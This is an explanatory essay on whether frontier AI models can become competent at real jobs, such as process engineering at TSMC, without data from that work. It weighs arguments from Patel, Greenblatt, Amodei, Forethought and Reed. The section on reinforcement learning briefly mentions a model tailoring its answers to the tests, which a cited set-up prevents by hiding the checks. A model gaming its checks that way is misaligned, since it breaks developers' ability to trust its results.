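# Whether frontier AI can learn economically valuable work without real-world training data from that work

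## The question, and how frontier models are trained

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its developer trains it first on a very large body of mostly public text, then on large numbers of practice tasks that a computer can check, many of them in programming. Much of paid work fits poorly into either stage. Plenty of text describes how people run a chip factory or a company, but a year of running one is hard to turn into an exercise that a program can grade quickly. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether a model could become good at such work anyway or would first need data from the work itself.

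The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posed a concrete version of the question in *Ryan Greenblatt*, his 2026 conversation with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He asked whether an AI that had never trained at TSMC could start work there and learn to improve the company's process engineering. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes chips to other companies' designs, and process engineering means choosing and tuning the steps that turn a silicon wafer into chips.

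Patel raised the example while restating a view he wanted to examine, that four or five years' worth of further progress after AI can do all AI research would produce a system that outperforms people at any job it is given, including jobs at TSMC. Greenblatt defended the example, granting that TSMC would not be in the AI's training data. He argued that practice on a very wide range of other tasks would have made the AI so good at adapting to unfamiliar situations that it would learn the job on site, without "a ton of cached knowledge" about being a TSMC engineer. Patel doubted that anyone could get an AI able to take over a chip plant or a company "without the relevant world data". He compared this to expecting today's coding ability from a model that had never practised on coding tasks. They did not settle the disagreement, and Patel called it an empirical question.

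The AI in this example is a future one. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and his median date for AI that beats all humans on the job is about 2033. A current model that failed at TSMC would therefore not refute him. The failure would still be informative, because his argument relies on a trend in how well training on some tasks carries over to others, and researchers can only measure that trend in current models.

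### Pretraining

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds it text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Over trillions of such corrections, the model learns grammar, facts and much of the reasoning in the text, because all of these help it predict the next token.

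Anthropic does not publish how it trains its Claude models, as Patel complains, and the fullest recent descriptions come from smaller developers that release their models' weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) reports a pretraining corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens for the model Beam, drawn from web pages, code, scientific material and PDF documents. A corpus like that covers far more subjects than any one person's reading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and the low-pass filters used in electronics. Patents, conference papers, management casebooks and textbooks on semiconductor manufacturing are also public text, and a model with a corpus like Beam's has very probably trained on a lot of it.

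### Reinforcement learning, followed through one task

After pretraining, models practise tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, traces the current wave of RLVR to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers later added other kinds of task. A task, together with the software the model acts in and the check that scores the result, is called an environment. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

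One example of a task is a GitHub bug report about a function that merges two tables of data but doesn't work properly. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar example. AI developers collect such reports in bulk. The GLM-5 team gathered real bug reports and the code changes that programmers had submitted in response, and used them to build more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages (*GLM-5*, 2026).

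The developer first packs the code and a programmer's usual tools into a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that can exist in any number of identical copies. In the set-up that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the container has no internet connection, so the model cannot look up the fix. The environment also needs a check that agrees with the task. *UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns models that operate graphical interfaces, gives the requirement in a form that applies equally to code. Let E₀ be the starting state, E* a state in which the task is complete, and R the checking program. Then

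R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1,

so the check must fail the untouched environment and pass the finished one. Even this does not guarantee a good check, because a program can satisfy both conditions and still miss what the instruction meant.

The model starts with a prompt that contains the bug report and a list of the commands it may use. It writes a command, the container runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, one bug typically takes 15 to 50 actions. The model then submits its change. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

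*Train What You Deploy* (2026) adds the checking program to the container only after the model has finished, so the model can't tailor its answer to the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Environments can also be faulty. In the collection the paper used, 6.9% of the tasks were invalid, most of them because they failed the check on their own starting state.

A single 0 or 1 is not much to learn from, so the developer runs the same task several times and compares the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives groups of 8 to 16 rollouts for each bug. Under a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rollout i receives the score

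Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is its reward. If two rollouts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25, the two successes score about +1.7 each and the six failures about −0.6. The training program then changes the weights so that the tokens in the successful rollouts become more probable in their context and those in the failures less so. This is the weight update, and with it the task has left its trace on the model. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Practice of this kind therefore helps only with work that the model can already do some of the time.

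*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular training methods give every token in a rollout the same credit. If the tests pass at the end, a shrewd diagnosis and a pointless detour get equal credit, and only the average over many rollouts distinguishes them. Training therefore takes many rollouts. The Beam model went through more than 100 million in four weeks, on about 10,500 processors.

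Results vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of bugs solved from 30% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of the same kind of GitHub problem. *What Broke & Why* reports that an attempt to train a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters (weights), on the same kind of task failed, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of the set-up.

Such large numbers of rollouts are practical because the task is replayable, meaning the developer can reset it and run many attempts in parallel from the same starting state. Patel calls such tasks "grindable" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand copies of a code repository, but they cannot all try the same checkout page on Amazon's real site, because Amazon would detect and block them.

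Developers now train their models on much more than bug reports. The Beam report lists web search, mathematics and science, general tool use and "professional knowledge work" among its reinforcement learning tasks. Zarov and colleagues trained on 147 environments. The GLM-5 team built an environment in which the model designs slides and a program checks the layout. Frontier developers do not publish lists of their training tasks, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model that does well at some kind of work was trained on it.

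The main question about this second stage is how much transfer it produces, meaning how much training on one kind of task improves the model at another. Transfer is near when the tasks are alike, such as fixing bugs in two different repositories, and far when they are not, such as fixing bugs and improving chip yields. The line between near and far depends on how one describes the tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary that mostly sides with Greenblatt, raises this problem against a position it ascribes to Patel, that AI learns only what it has verified examples of. It asks which examples taught current models everything they can do and, if the skills came from simpler examples, how simple those examples can be. Patel's own statements are more cautious than that position, but the problem remains for anyone who claims that a model has had no training in a domain.

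### Learning after training

Most models' weights stop changing once the developer releases them. A model can still learn within a session, which is called in-context learning, because everything in the session so far, such as documents, instructions and the results of its own actions, shapes what it produces next. Amodei recalls an early case in which a model, given a list of house sizes and prices, would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen in training. He says in-context learning today is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A session of a million tokens holds what would take a person days or weeks to read.

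Continual learning here means updating a model's weights from experience after deployment. It exists in narrow forms. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. Its developer keeps training it on more than 400 million requests a day, but only to predict which edits users will accept. A model that learned the habits of one firm would have far less data to learn from.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or attempt. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans. He doesn't show how he got this figure, so it is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Amodei agrees that there is a gap, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens and no human encounters trillions of words. Models do much better within a session, but this takes far more memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open model, Patel calculates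 that each token in a session takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights hold about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, a 35-million-fold difference. This comparison doesn't directly measure learning, only storage, but it explains why a developer cannot simply let one session run for years.

Domain-specific real-world data are records of people or machines doing a kind of work, or feedback from doing it. They include a chip plant's log of machine settings and the defects that followed, but not text that describes the work, such as a textbook chapter on chip defects. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have not written down or cannot write down, so even a very large corpus does not contain it directly.

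### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI can do work it has no training data for" can mean at least three things.

Read literally, learning work without real-world data from it means becoming competent with no information about the domain at all. Almost nobody defends the claim that this is possible, and it is nearly irrelevant to frontier models because of how developers train them. A model deployed at TSMC has already trained on much of what the public knows about making chips, and one that takes over a company has trained on many management books. Greenblatt's AI learns about TSMC on site, and Amodei's case for optimism rests partly on the breadth of pretrained knowledge. An argument that only shows a model can't become competent with no information doesn't refute either of them.

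A more serious claim is that public text about the domain, plus general skill from practice elsewhere, would make the model good at the work on its first day. Amodei comes close to this when he suggests that broad knowledge alone "may get us to the point where the models are better at everything". Patel's best counterexample is that a very bright new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt had already asked how long clever people who were out of their depth had had to learn. He replied to the Iran case by replacing the graduate with a quick generalist who has time to train, practise and talk to people. That is reasonable, but it abandons the claim of competence on the first day.

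Greenblatt argues that an AI at TSMC could start out without the necessary competence and gain it quickly by learning on the job. Patel agrees with much of this. In his essay, he expects that by the end of 2027 RLVR will have made models competent enough to do real work "even on projects off the training distribution". They disagree about how the AI would then become an expert. Greenblatt expects it to do so through a scaled-up form of in-context learning, or something like it. Patel thinks the model's weights have to be updated with what it learns, and that models trained with current methods learn too little from the small amount of experience that one job provides.

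Under this last claim, the AI receives domain-specific real-world data after it starts work, through feedback, documents and the results of its own decisions. Both men therefore expect data from the work to play a part at TSMC. They disagree about whether the AI needs a large amount before it is useful, and whether a modest amount is enough once it has started work.

### What "competent" could mean

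The word also covers very different standards. A useful assistant does parts of the job while someone else checks the output and makes the decisions. An average practitioner could do the job of an ordinary engineer or manager. When an AI has sole charge, the plant's output or the company's survival depends on its judgement, and no one else is there to catch its mistakes.

Patel and Greenblatt switch between these standards without saying so. When Patel speaks of an AI that will "take over a fab and produce more chips", he is asking about sole charge. Greenblatt answers with an AI that is good at "being an engineer at TSMC", which is a practitioner's job. Patel's favourite example also shifts. In the conversation, the AI outmanoeuvres Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. In the essay, it gives better advice than Johnson could on winning his Senate seat, and advising leaves more room for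 error than being the candidate.

Even in work that looks easy, an assistant can fall far short of a practitioner. Patel says that models do perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, an all-text task, and that he still hires people for it because he cannot coach a model to improve as he would an employee. The standard he put to Amodei was a video editor who, after six months on the job, has learned Patel's tastes and those of his audience. Amodei guessed, at roughly even odds, that AI would meet that standard in one to three years. Greenblatt says that current models can match mediocre researchers in his own field, machine learning, but that mediocre researchers are not much help. In a field like that, a model could match an ordinary practitioner and still change very little.

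## The argument that broad training is enough

People who expect AI to learn jobs without a lot of data from each one have different reasons, and any one of these could be wrong while the others hold. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening now as pretraining did years ago, and that models will begin to generalise from it as they did from pretraining. Greenblatt expects automated AI researchers to invent much better ways of learning. A third argument, from a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, is that each skill a developer adds makes the next one cheaper to add, until a model can learn a new job from a few examples.

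### Amodei and the lesson of GPT-2

Amodei was at OpenAI when it built its first GPT models, and his argument starts from what he remembers of them. OpenAI trained GPT-1, he told Patel in February 2026, on a narrow body of literary text, fan fiction as he recalls, of about a billion words. The researchers could measure how well a model predicted other kinds of text, and progress on the fiction carried over poorly. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only with text that varied did models start to generalise. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

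1. A model that learns from a narrow range of material generalises poorly, and one that learns from a broad range generalises well.
2. Reinforcement learning is no different from pretraining in this respect.
3. Developers are broadening reinforcement learning, from competition mathematics to code and now to many other tasks.

C: Therefore, models will increasingly do well at tasks for which nobody built an environment.

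The history only partly supports the first premise. GPT-2 was also larger than GPT-1 and trained on more text, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of breadth. Amodei's own list of what drives progress, which he says he wrote in 2017, includes computing power, data quantity and data breadth as separate items.

Amodei supports the second premise by pointing to how steadily models improve. He says that performance on mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. This means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the amount of training by roughly the same factor. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had complained that no public trend for reinforcement learning compares with the one for pretraining. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on charts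 of OpenAI's early reasoning models, that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Amodei and Ord could both be right, since a log-linear trend can be very regular and still require very large increases in training. But the contest trend covers a kind of task the model practised, so it doesn't measure transfer to other kinds.

A scrape of the web brings in subjects that nobody asked for, but somebody has to build each reinforcement learning environment, so the tasks are limited to what people thought of and a program could score. Broadening from mathematics to code to office software may leave out the same kinds of work at every stage.

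Patel's main objection concerns what developers spend their money on. In the December essay, he wrote that a supply chain of companies builds environments that teach models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs) is not close. People, he wrote, don't rehearse every program they might one day need. He added that developers can't be paying for these environments just to automate AI research, because an AI researcher has no use for a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

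Patel asked Amodei the same question two months later, using the office messaging program Slack as one of his examples. Amodei wouldn't speak for other companies. He said Anthropic isn't trying to teach the model every skill, just as pretraining doesn't try to show it every possible combination of words. The company collects many environments, he said, "because we want to generalize".

That answer removes the contradiction, but it also makes the spending weak evidence for either man's view. A developer would build thousands of environments whether it wanted to cover skills one by one or to train broadly, though its choice of tasks might differ. For breadth alone, an unusual puzzle is as useful as a spreadsheet task, and more useful if the model has already practised on many spreadsheets. The demand for Excel environments is therefore slight evidence for Patel's view, though a company whose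 customers use Excel has reason to train on it anyway. Greenblatt's guess is slight evidence against Patel's view. He told Patel he would bet that randomly chosen training environments for Mythos, an Anthropic model, look very different from what people use the model for, and that transfer plus a small amount of realistic data makes up the difference. Anthropic could settle that bet by publishing a sample of the environments.

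Patel also considered a more mundane explanation, that it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than to have the model learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for skills like using a browser or terminal. But most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, and he thinks people underestimate how many. In the interview, Amodei responded with the example of coding. He said users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it reads the existing code at the start and learns within the session what might take a new employee six months. Patel answered that code is unusual because programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer needs, and he wasn't sure how many other jobs have anything like it. This seems right, and it makes success at coding weaker evidence about work in a chip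 plant, where engineers haven't written down some of what they know.

Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", will arrive within ten years. He assigns about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan. The other half is for the possibility that AI will fall short on tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel suggested that anyone who puts so much weight on verification can't really believe that models generalise. Amodei said he is almost sure of success because models already generalise substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. If he is wrong, he expects models to do everything checkable but only some of the rest.

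He gave no figures for this. Greenblatt has the same impression, and told Patel that it is hard to name a domain, even one where work is difficult to verify, in which models didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos. But developers also changed the pretraining over those years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to transfer from checkable tasks.

Amodei's examples also combine two separate difficulties. There is no agreed way to judge a novel, while a Mars mission has a very clear test of success, but the result takes years and nobody can repeat the attempt a thousand times. Running a company and raising a chip plant's yield (the share of its chips that work) also give clear feedback that is slow and scarce. If models generalise from mathematics to essay writing as well as Amodei believes, that would be good evidence that they can cope without a clear test, and much weaker evidence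 that they can cope with slow, scarce feedback.

### Greenblatt's route through automated AI research

In Greenblatt's account, the AI that starts work at TSMC is several steps removed from today's models, so he can accept that today's models generalise less well than Amodei thinks. He described the steps to Patel roughly as follows.

| Step | Timing or size | His stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
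| AI practises small, checkable research tasks until it can do all AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 | Expects transfer to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing" |
| Automated researchers speed up AI progress | Four or five years of progress in one year | "Maybe my median expectation" |
| They train AI that is extremely good at learning unfamiliar tasks | Part of the same burst of progress | The "most prosaic story", with other routes possible |
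| That AI learns any job on arrival and beats all humans at it | Median around 2033, and probably within a year of full automation | Expects "pretty good transfer"; gives no probability |

The practice tasks in the first step look much like coding environments. A model might get eight H100 AI processors and have to train another model, about the size of GPT-2, to a given standard as fast as possible. Partial progress is visible, which it often isn't in mathematics, and Greenblatt says that separate improvements in machine learning usually add up. He thinks the decisions for very large experiments are the hardest part of the job to check, because a developer gets only a few tries at them.

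The second step has to work without much more computing power, since nobody can build many data centres in a year. Greenblatt estimates that five years' worth of overall progress would then take about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms. He thinks such gains are possible because past ones were large. He believes a developer could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with the computing power used to train GPT-3.

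For the third step, he imagines a huge number of environments in which the AI has to work out its situation, has limited resources, and ends up worse off if it makes a mistake. His evidence that AI can get better at working out a situation comes from large codebases. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet could perhaps understand a codebase as well as a person does after a day. Current models may understand as much in an hour as a person does after a few weeks, but they then level off well short of someone who has worked on the code for two years. These are his impressions, not measurements, and coding is the kind of work where the most is written down. He also thinks most domains are "fundamentally pretty shallow", so a generalist who learns quickly can soon start working in them. If process engineering at TSMC is an exception, the point where the AI levels off matters more there than how quickly it learns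 at first.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends the last step at greater length in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The argument rests on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but DeepMind's learning algorithm AlphaZero masters both games if it trains on each. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory. So if automated researchers find an algorithm that learns from very little data, it should work on real jobs even if they developed it entirely on digital tasks, and even if the networks it trains still generalise badly.

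The distinction answers the objection that the whole chain fails because reinforcement learning transfers poorly. The examples are less convincing about how much data is needed. AlphaZero needs millions of games of chess or Go, and it can play as many against itself as its computers allow. Transformers for images and sound learn from enormous datasets. Both cases show that an algorithm can move to a new domain where data is plentiful. TSMC would need an algorithm that can also learn a new domain from little data, and of the three examples only human learning does that.

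Forethought proposes a test in which researchers would develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and antiquated government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks. They would keep revising the algorithm until it transferred. That would be good evidence if it worked. Forethought says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become over time, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency. It puts more hope in a stronger form of in-context learning, in which the AI would store internal representations instead of a list of words.

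Greenblatt and Amodei also rely on in-context learning, and how good it already is is open to dispute. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a piece in the newsletter Second Thoughts, questions both the common assertion that models learn efficiently within a session and the idea that sample efficiency is one ability. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours, guessing the rule of a puzzle from two examples and learning a new job may have little in common. If so, a model could get much better at puzzles and codebases while barely improving at learning a factory job.

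Patel disputes an earlier step in the argument. He finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child will work out how to build a system that has them, when people have been trying for most of a century. But people can design abilities they don't have, as the builders of AlphaZero did when they made a system that played Go better than they could. Forethought raises a more troublesome version of Patel's worry, which it calls the "paradigm tax". When AI first matches human researchers, it will rely on millions of posts, tutorials and code files that people wrote about current techniques. If it then invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be no such material about the new design, and an AI that still needs many examples to learn may understand its own invention poorly. Forethought expects this to slow the process down, but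 would be surprised if this and other data problems together more than doubled the time it takes.

In the interview, Patel said that an AI designing its successor would need some way to tell whether the successor will be good at running a business or negotiating a trade deal, and that nobody can put those tasks into a software container. OpenAI's employees, he said, found out that GPT-4.5 was disappointing by using it. Greenblatt gave three answers. First, training on varied environments should transfer well by default, and developers can hold some environments back to check that it does. Second, they can try the AI on real tasks that take a few days and infer something about how it would do on longer ones. Third, even if the AI can't handle politics, AI that is excellent at research on chips, factories and robots would transform the world.

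The third answer works for politics but not for TSMC, because Greenblatt's list of things the AI would need to be good at includes building chip plants and orchestrating factories. Those skills are close to the job that the argument was supposed to show the AI could learn.

In Forethought's scenario, AI still learns each job from records of people doing it, even after a burst of progress. For every job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, producing about 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one position would take longer to learn because the AI would have to shadow the only person who has them. Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year, but this depends as much on those companies agreeing to deals as on the algorithm.

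### Escape velocity

The third argument began as a reply to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he claims that a large share of what people call better algorithms is really better data. He compares two families of open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data aimed at the abilities that people test, and likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth.

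Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and for replicas of particular websites, much as programmers once wrote down specialists' reasoning as rules in "expert systems". Millidge thinks the need for so much of this material suggests that models lack the core of what learning is. Covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow.

It is still unclear how much of the progress came from paid experts. Greenblatt told Patel that removing the last couple of doublings in expert data would make little difference to AI research, and that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Millidge had suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel says he is now running such an experiment with a student,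 Jerry Han.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread called Millidge's view reasonable but set out the opposite one. AI companies have built a pipeline that finds a valuable skill the models lack, builds data and environments for it, and adds them to the next training run. Even if nothing else changed, this might automate most jobs within a decade or so. The commenter also gave reasons to expect faster progress. Models already generalise to some tasks outside their training. Claude, for example, was getting better at the video game Pokémon without having trained on it. As models grow and train on a wider range of tasks, each new skill may need less training than the one before, until they reach "escape velocity" and can learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do. AI is also taking over parts of the pipeline. Even if neither of these speeds up progress enough, faster AI research should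 still bring a better method within years rather than decades, an argument close to Greenblatt's.

Two different quantities have to fall here, and it helps to write them separately. Let cₙ be the amount of training that the nth skill takes and pₙ the price of providing one unit of it. The total bill for N skills is then

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_N c_N.

Transfer lowers c, and automating the pipeline lowers p. Cheaper environments could make Millidge's brute-force route affordable with no transfer at all, but escape velocity in the strict sense requires c to fall a long way. Suppose that p stays constant and cₙ falls in proportion to 1/√n. Ten thousand skills then take only about 200 times as much training as the first, instead of 10,000 times as much without transfer. But the last skill still takes a hundredth of the training that the first one did. If the first took a million attempts, the last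 takes 10,000, which is easy for a spreadsheet task but impossible for running a particular company, which a chief executive can do only once. So the pipeline could succeed commercially over a large part of office work without producing a model that learns on arrival.

The curve is hard to interpret because developers first add the skills that are easiest to check and simulate. The remaining skills may be harder, so c could stop falling, or rise, even while transfer improves. The Pokémon example doesn't help much here, because a model can restart the game at will and the web has many walkthroughs of it.

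Patel offers what is probably the best objection. A biologist told him and an AI researcher over dinner that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. He argues that nobody is going to build a training pipeline for how macrophages look on one laboratory's slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. A job involves a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and they change from one day to the next, so training a model one task at a time would never cover them all. Another commenter in the thread, citing the blogger Steve Newman, made the related point that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. This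 commenter expected AI in 2030 to complete only about half of the tasks that take one to three years, too few to replace managers.

Someone who believes in escape velocity can reply that it is meant to handle tasks like the macrophage one. If c gets small enough, the biologist shows the model a few slides and corrects it twice, and nobody needs a pipeline. That is a fair reply, but it depends on a forecast of how fast c will fall, and hardly anyone outside the AI companies can see the trend. The first commenter knew this, and wished for figures on what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that coding has had, and on whether models are generalising further as they grow. When asked whether Millidge's view or the opposite was right, the commenter answered "I don't know", but put substantial weight on the opposite. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another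 can supply some small-scale measurements.

### The founders who had no dataset

Another argument used to support all of these is that Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without first studying complete records of thousands of other people founding companies. No such records exist, and they hardly could, because a founder has far too many thoughts to write down and many of them aren't in words. Founding a company therefore can't require a dataset of such records.

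This argument shows that some kind of learner could run a company without large amounts of data from running companies, but not that a language model trained by present methods could. Amodei, who is optimistic, told Patel that models start from random weights, while brains start with structure inherited from evolution. He suggests that pretraining is somewhere between evolution and human learning, which would give models a partial substitute for that inheritance. Nobody knows whether pretraining substitutes for the parts that founders use.

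The founders also had more relevant experience than the argument implies. Bezos had worked in finance for years, dealing with colleagues, budgets and people who wanted things from him, and he then learned to run Amazon by running it. The famous founders are also a selected group. Many people try to build a large company and fail, so the record shows only that a few humans out of a large number succeed with little specific data. An AI company could copy that by launching thousands of businesses and keeping the ones that survive, but then it would be collecting real-world data at great expense.

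Patel uses the comparison with people to argue that current models fall short. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who reasons that AGI will be able to fit into the economy immediately because skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants already do. Patel agrees about AGI. If today's models were like that, he argues, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, since a model can read all of a company's messages in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. In December 2025 adoption was nowhere near that level, and he concluded that the models lacked the ability. Amodei blames much of the delay on legal review, security checks and slow decisions by managers, so slow adoption alone doesn't show that the models lack the ability. But the example of human founders supports Greenblatt more than Amodei, because it shows only that a good enough way of learning exists,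 and Greenblatt's AI researchers would still have to find it.

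## The argument that practice in the domain is needed

Greenblatt and Forethought both imagine AI improving inside a data centre until it can learn any job. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would fail however clever the automated researchers were. He doesn't expect a "datacenter of geniuses" with little contact with the economy to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. Reed warns readers that he is often flippant, but his argument has a clear structure:

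1. Becoming good at almost any kind of work takes practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have the data that such practice requires.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data (training data that an AI produces) can't fix it either.
5. So the data will have to come from deploying AI throughout the economy.

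The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed predicts that an isolated AI would keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at the work those tests stand for. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to arrive through slow and expensive deployment.

### Skill and practice

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how uneven current models are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments. Reed reports that, by the company's own account, one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a frontier model. Patel mentioned a press report that Google was paying close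 to $2 billion for Mechanize, which suggests that buyers still value this kind of work.

Unevenness shows that transfer is incomplete, but not how much occurs. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, and says that if it did, AI companies would have done more to demonstrate it by now. That is weak evidence, because these companies publish little about their training. But Forethought, which rejects his conclusion, also says that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited". The premise that transfer is limited therefore looks roughly right for today's models.

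The need for practice is less of a problem for Greenblatt's future AI, which would practise after it started work. One of Reed's own examples is a law firm partner in her fifties who will beat the firm's trainees every time. But she needed only one career's worth of practice, far less than today's models need. The premise that practice is needed doesn't establish how much a better learner would need, or whether it has to come before the work starts.

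### Text about a task and records of the task

The most useful part of Reed's essay distinguishes text about a task from a record of someone doing it. He argues that for most work, the training corpus contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but not the steps people took. A model that predicts the next word of a management book learns to write management books rather than to manage. Code is the main exception because the text is the work. Reed compares training on text about a task to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

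He suggests imagining how good coding models would be if the internet had never existed but the researchers and computers were the same. He guesses that progress would have been painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most kinds of work are in that position now.

Reed's test case is Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says that Claude writes compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at giving advice that wins. This is one player's impression, but it illustrates the distinction well. The example also exposes a gap in the argument, because Dominion has fixed rules. A programmer could implement the game in software and let a model play millions of games against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Developers don't need recorded practice if they can generate it, so Reed's argument applies only to work where they can do neither,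 that is, where practice hasn't been recorded and can't be generated.

The distinction is also less sharp outside games. A contract is part of a lawyer's work much as a program is part of a programmer's, and court judgments often set out the arguments that won and the ones that lost. But finished documents leave out a lot. Forethought gives the example of a dataset that contains completed financial models in Excel but not the steps taken to build them. It calls this a problem of data coverage, as distinct from having too few examples of a skill or having poor ones. The enormous size of pretraining corpora is therefore no answer to Reed, because more of the same text wouldn't fill the gap.

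### Whether management leaves no data

Reed's third premise relies on the fact that a learner with no relevant data learns nothing, even if it can get a thousand times more out of each example. But some relevant data do exist for management.

Running a company produces e-mail, chat messages, budgets, accounts and board minutes. Much of this is a record of the work itself. An e-mail rejecting a supplier's price is itself the rejection, and the accounts show some of the consequences. Listed companies publish their accounts, and American regulators released a large collection of Enron's e-mail after the company collapsed, but most of this material is private, as Reed himself says when he discusses the implications of his view. He thinks that organisations with proprietary data on real economic activity have much more power than they realise, and that Europe has a rich stockpile of such data.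 He also qualifies his claim that the data don't exist, adding "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models.

For management, the third premise mostly reduces to the second, that AI companies don't have the data. Sample efficiency therefore matters again, because a model that needs records from ten thousand firms may never get them, but a model that can learn from a single firm's archive only needs that firm to grant access.

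Current models are a long way from that. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many and possibly more than a million times. He also calculates from published scaling laws that making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by only about a factor of ten. A much more data-efficient learner would therefore need a new way of learning, which Forethought expects automated researchers to find.

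Patel adds that inefficiency may not matter for common office tasks, since one expensive round of training can serve every customer. This is a good reply to Reed's second premise for work that many people do in much the same way, but it doesn't help much with the decisions that make one company different from another.

Even a complete archive would have gaps. The minutes may record a board's decision to close a factory, but not the earlier conversation that settled it. More importantly, an archive shows only what happened after a firm raised its prices, not what would have happened if it had kept them the same. A developer could compare many firms, but those that raised prices probably differed from the others in ways that affected both the decision and the result. A model could learn from these records what managers pay attention to and what they usually do next, but it is much less clear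 that it could learn to make better decisions than they did.

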